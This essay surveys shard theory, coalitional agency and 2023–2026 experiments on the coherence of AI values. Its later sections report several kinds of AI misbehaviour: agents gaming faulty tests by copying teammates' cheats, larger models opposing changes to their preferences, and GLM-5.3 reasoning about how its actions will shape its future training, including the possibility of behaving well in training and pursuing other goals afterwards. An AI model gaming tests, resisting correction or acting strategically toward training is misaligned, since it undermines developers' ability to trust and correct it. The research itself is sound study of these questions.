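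Suppose the agent has a mushroom pizza, which is worth 1 to each of its two subagents. Pepperoni is worth 4 to the first and 0 to the second, and anchovy is worth 0 to the first and 4 to the second. Each subagent vetoes the other's favourite, so the agent keeps the mushroom pizza. But the subagents could agree to toss a coin and order pepperoni if it lands heads and anchovy if it lands tails. Each would then expect ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2 instead of 1, so both should accept the coin toss. After the toss, the agent acts as though it ranked one of the two toppings above everything else. A single agent that added up the two utilities would also avoid mushroom, which totals 2, while pepperoni and anchovy each total 4.

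The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that an agent must complete its preferences to avoid dominated strategies. The usual argument for completing them is that someone who cannot rank, say, medicine against music might give up a job in medicine for one in music, and then give up music for the same medical job at lower pay. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they end up worse off than they started. Thornley proposes that agents never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. This rule blocks the second swap without requiring the person to rank medicine against music. Sami Petersen has since proved that agents with incomplete preferences can plan in a way that avoids dominated strategies.

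An agent of this kind can also accept the coin toss without deciding whether pepperoni is better than anchovy, since both subagents prefer the toss to mushroom. So the pizza argument gives the agent a reason to make a binding agreement, but its underlying preferences may stay incomplete. An observer might find it hard to tell such an agent from one that had merged its values, at least in the situations the agreement covers.

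The model also assumes two fixed subagents, each with stable utilities and a veto. But reinforcement keeps changing the strength of shards, and a strong shard can outbid a weak one, which has no veto. The argument would apply to shards only after some of them had developed into something like agents that can make and keep agreements, a step that shard theory leaves out.

### Ngo's later work on coalitions

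Ngo has since questioned whether even full agents would merge in this way. He started from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It shows that, under assumptions that seem reasonable, if a group of expected utility maximisers combine into one, the combined agent must maximise a weighted average of their utility functions. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. If a is Alice's share, b is Bob's and w is the weight on Alice, the combined agent maximises w × a + (1 − w) × b. No value of w makes it prefer a fair split. It gives Alice all the cake if w is above ½ and Bob all of it if w is below ½. If w is exactly ½, it is indifferent to who gets the cake, so a tiny incentive could lead it to give everything to either of them.

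Critics replied that much of this depends on the unusual way Alice and Bob value cake. If each extra slice were worth less than the last, with utilities of √a and √b, equal weights would lead to an even split. Another critic argued that the two should want an agreement that neither could improve on without making the other worse off, and that the agents that reach such an agreement are those that maximise a weighted sum.

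Ngo replied that such an agreement requires a great deal of trust. A marriage might be most efficient if one partner made every decision and took full account of the other's wishes, but few people would accept this, because the partner in charge could stop caring. Instead, people keep some power for themselves and accept some inconsistency. Dai suggested that two AIs could solve the problem by jointly building a successor and checking the code it runs. Ngo thought this would work only if the code contained an explicit utility function, and a neural network that nobody can interpret does not contain one. It is unclear how much of this distrust would exist between shards within one network, since no shard can leave the network.

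In *Coalitional agency* (2024), Ngo applied bargaining to the goals within one mind. He treats goals as subagents that try to preserve themselves, and adds a further goal of systematizing the others. Goals cannot always be preserved unchanged, because concepts change. If a medieval believer whose main goal is to get their soul into heaven concludes that souls do not exist, they have to drop or adapt the goal. But goals that gained influence early may keep some of it even after other goals have become much more sophisticated, as childhood ambitions often do.

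On this view, an AI might resist turning into a maximiser of one simple quantity because doing so would work against its existing goals. Ngo called the idea speculative and vague, with several weak points. The subagents would need to understand their situation, and it is not clear why a later, smarter version of an agent would honour commitments that an earlier version made in ignorance. He hoped agents would see the value of being able to trust their future selves.

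Ngo accepts that coalitions and utility maximisers become the same thing at the limit of perfect planning. He thinks that limit is very far away, at the point where an AI can plan in the real world as precisely as the best chess programs plan in chess. He expects coalitions to be the better model even for AIs well beyond human ability, so the balance of power inside an AI would matter for a long time. He suggests that human oversight could affect that balance even if the AI could evade oversight. A subagent that shared human values might gain influence over the others simply because it could warn people about them.

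## Tests on trained systems from 2023 to 2026

The maze network that Turner cites as evidence for shards is small and simple. Other researchers have since tested language models, which are far more capable, but most of these tests measure consistency and provide little evidence about how many values a model has.

### A maze agent with two goals

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that another team had trained by reinforcement learning on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. The network was rewarded only for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Heading for the top-right corner therefore worked about as well in training as heading for the cheese.

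When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the corner instead. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a statistical model that used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, was right 82.4%. The layout of the maze therefore had some influence on which goal the network pursued.

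This alone would not show that the network has two separate values, because a shopper with one fixed set of preferences also goes to the nearer of two shops. But the shopper would care only about walking distance. The network was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps to reach it. Shard theory would predict this if the sight of nearby cheese activates a cheese shard.

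The researchers also looked inside the network, where activity about halfway through takes the form of 128 grids, called channels. Eleven of these track the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from another maze. The network's most likely move at the point where the routes split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in only 11% when it was in the same place.

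Changing one number out of 32,768 often sent the network to a chosen part of the maze, as though cheese were there. This worked less well when the chosen part was far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of these edits, so the network probably had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

The best evidence that the two goals are separate comes from a different edit. The researchers recorded how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted that difference while the network ran. This made the network much less likely to go for the cheese. A similar edit made it more likely to go to the corner, and both edits worked when combined. However, the first edit often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so it may have removed the network's information about where the cheese was without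 changing its motivation.

The study supports the claim that training with one simple reward can produce more than one goal. It cannot show what a capable system would do with those goals, because the maze network cannot reflect on its goals or reach a compromise between them, which is how Turner and Ngo expect values to merge. Both goals are locations in a small maze, so the study provides no evidence about whether training produces large-scale goals.

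### Whether language models' preferences fit one utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models for coherence in the decision theorists' sense. They gave each model pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made it choose one from each pair by answering only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and pooled the answers.

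They then looked for the utility function that best fitted each model's choices. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ turns a score into a probability using the standard bell curve. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are ½, the score is 1 and the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

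The larger the model, the better a single utility function predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This is a clear tendency, but the utilities still failed to predict many answers.

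One experiment, by Mazeika and colleagues, bears on the scale of models' goals. Models chose between $1,000 immediately and a different sum between one and 60 months later. The larger models' choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward's value falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Distant rewards therefore keep more of their value than they would if value fell by a constant percentage each month. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models give considerable weight to the future. This is weak evidence of large-scale goals, since the money was hypothetical and the longest delay was five years.

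Forced choice also makes preferences look more complete than they may be. Someone who cannot rank medicine against music still has to pick one, and will seem to prefer whichever they pick more often. Mazeika and colleagues treated greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness, so their method could easily miss the incomplete preferences that Thornley thinks an agent can safely keep. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on how models' stated preferences differ from their behaviour, warns that answers to two-option questions are very sensitive to framing. It cites a finding that models shift from "protective" to "personal" values when they no longer have to choose between two options.

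Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They repeated the utility experiment with five models and 50 outcomes, but had the models choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They also asked the question on its own for comparison. The overall ranking hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean identical rankings). This is unsurprising, since models generally prefer saving a life to receiving money, and receiving money to being in debt.

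Finer comparisons were much less stable. About 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. How many times more a model valued one outcome than another also varied. For the median pair, this ratio was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another, so a model that valued one outcome three times as much as another in a news article might value it more than seven times as much in a Reddit post. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay, but in none of them when it was writing a news article.

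Context affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most and Llama 8B, the smallest model, the least. If models' values merged as they became more capable, one would expect context to affect more capable models less, though five models are too few to establish a trend. Trhlik and colleagues also could not tell whether a model's preferences had changed or only its guess about what the user wanted.

Newer models still look coherent when researchers ask the questions in the original way. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting. But the paper fitted each of four topics separately, so the result does not show that one function covers all of a model's preferences. Its subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap", and a model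 whose stated preferences do not affect its behavior would not be goal-directed in Ngo's sense.

Models are less consistent when they have to give amounts. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models make numerical judgements about a person's preferences, such as how much the person would pay for an item. In examples involving flights, apartments and hotels, they found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. However, these judgements concern someone else's preferences, and a model might judge those inconsistently while having consistent preferences of its own.

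### Random errors on hard tasks

An agent with consistent preferences may still behave inconsistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is random. They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The researchers defined incoherence as variance divided by total error, which is bias² plus variance. It ranges from 0, for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, to 1, for a model whose errors are entirely random. Incoherence can rise even as a model improves. If bias² falls from 0.2 to 0.02 and variance falls from 0.2 to 0.08, total error drops from 0.4 to 0.1, but incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

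Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more random their errors were. This is partly because hard questions take longer. But among answers to the same question, those that followed longer reasoning were also less consistent, although about equally accurate.

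Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were no more coherent and sometimes less so, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, suggesting that they learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. The researchers concluded that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

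That conclusion is less secure than the measurements. Inconsistent answers may reflect ignorance rather than conflicting goals, as when a student who doesn't know the answer to a chemistry question guesses differently each time. The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believed that the models' training had rewarded roughly the right things. They acknowledged that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve. Averaging many attempts at a question also cut variance in proportion to the number of attempts, although an agent that acts in the world often cannot undo a step and try again.

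The findings of Mazeika and colleagues are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues asked models which outcome is better, pooled many short answers and treated the remaining inconsistency as noise. Hägele and colleagues gave models difficult tasks and treated such inconsistency as the result. Similarly, a chess player may always prefer winning to drawing but play the same difficult position differently on different days.

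The error measure is closer to Carlsmith's requirement that a power-seeking AI be able to carry out its plan. Larger models might therefore have increasingly consistent preferences and still fail at long plans. This would give people some protection, but developers have strong commercial reasons to make AI reliable on long tasks.

### Reasoning about future training

Most tests end when the task does, so they reveal little about whether a model cares what happens afterwards. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports some evidence on this question from transcripts of standard tests at the safety lab Apollo Research. The language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. For example, it considered that training might reinforce a bad action, making similar actions more likely later,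 and took this into account when deciding what to do. The researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and it appeared in tests that did not mention training.

The AI in Turner's diamond story reasons in the same way when it avoids changes that would weaken its values. In a related result, *Utility Engineering* found that larger models were more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had reversed. GLM-5.3 seemed to believe it was protecting goals its developers wanted. But a model with harmful goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and pursue those goals afterwards.

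This is evidence that a model can consider effects beyond its current task, which is part of what Ngo meant by scale. It does not show that GLM-5.3 has a large-scale goal, because the model reasoned this way only occasionally, and a model could think about its next round of training without caring about anything more distant.

Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning developed from reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has described reasoning about tests and rewards in one of its own models, so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was being tested. If Højmark and Newman are right, thinking about reward helped the model they studied think further ahead. That would fit Turner's estimate that agents will probably come to care at least somewhat about reward, but complicate the picture of the baby who values juice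 and has no concept of reward.

### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether AI agents behave consistently when their teammates do not. Across 17 experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 agents programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code would fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Most of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

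When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

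Two shards, one for following rules and one for passing tests, could explain these results if a teammate's example activates the second. But an agent with a single goal, such as handing in work that will be accepted, might change its behavior in much the same way without changing its goal, because the example gives it new information about what the team accepts and working code that passes the test.

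Vaid found that information alone could have a large effect on cheating. Of 68 lone agents told that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 cheated without seeing an example. Of 68 team agents who received neither that information nor an example, 4 cheated.

Evidence from inside a model could help decide between these explanations. Vaid trained a probe, a simple detector that reads a network's internal activity, to recognise when someone had told Llama-3.1-8B that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for having explicit permission, the model scored 0.49 after seeing a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without the label. The model therefore seems to have treated the example partly as permission. This is evidence about what the model took the rules to be, not about what it values. The probe also only read the network's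 activity, whereas Mini and colleagues changed the activity inside their maze agent and observed what the agent did next.

### Shard theory and agents that reason in text

Many AI agents now write out their reasoning before they act, which gives researchers evidence that was scarce when Pope and Turner proposed shard theory. In the forum discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, the participant who thought the theory fitted current language models agreed that these models do not treat reward as their goal, but expected this to change as models become smarter and reflect more. A smarter network might form an accurate concept of reward, whereas a simpler one represents only the things that usually accompany it. GLM-5.3's reasoning about reinforcement suggests that some models already have such a concept, whether or not reward is their goal.

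An agent's written reasoning also becomes part of its context, because the agent reads it before deciding what to do next. Vaid's experiments show that the effect of a conversation can be strong but temporary. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. The figure was 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared, at 39% against 32%. The network was the same throughout, so the conversation must have caused the difference, whereas a shard would still be there when a new conversation began.

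An agent's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what drives it, since models can leave out the real causes of their behaviour. Longer reasoning also doesn't necessarily make an agent more unified. Turner and Ngo expect reflection to bring an agent's values together, but the models that Hägele and colleagues tested became less consistent the longer they reasoned. But those models were mostly working on science questions and code, and had no reason to examine conflicts among their own values.
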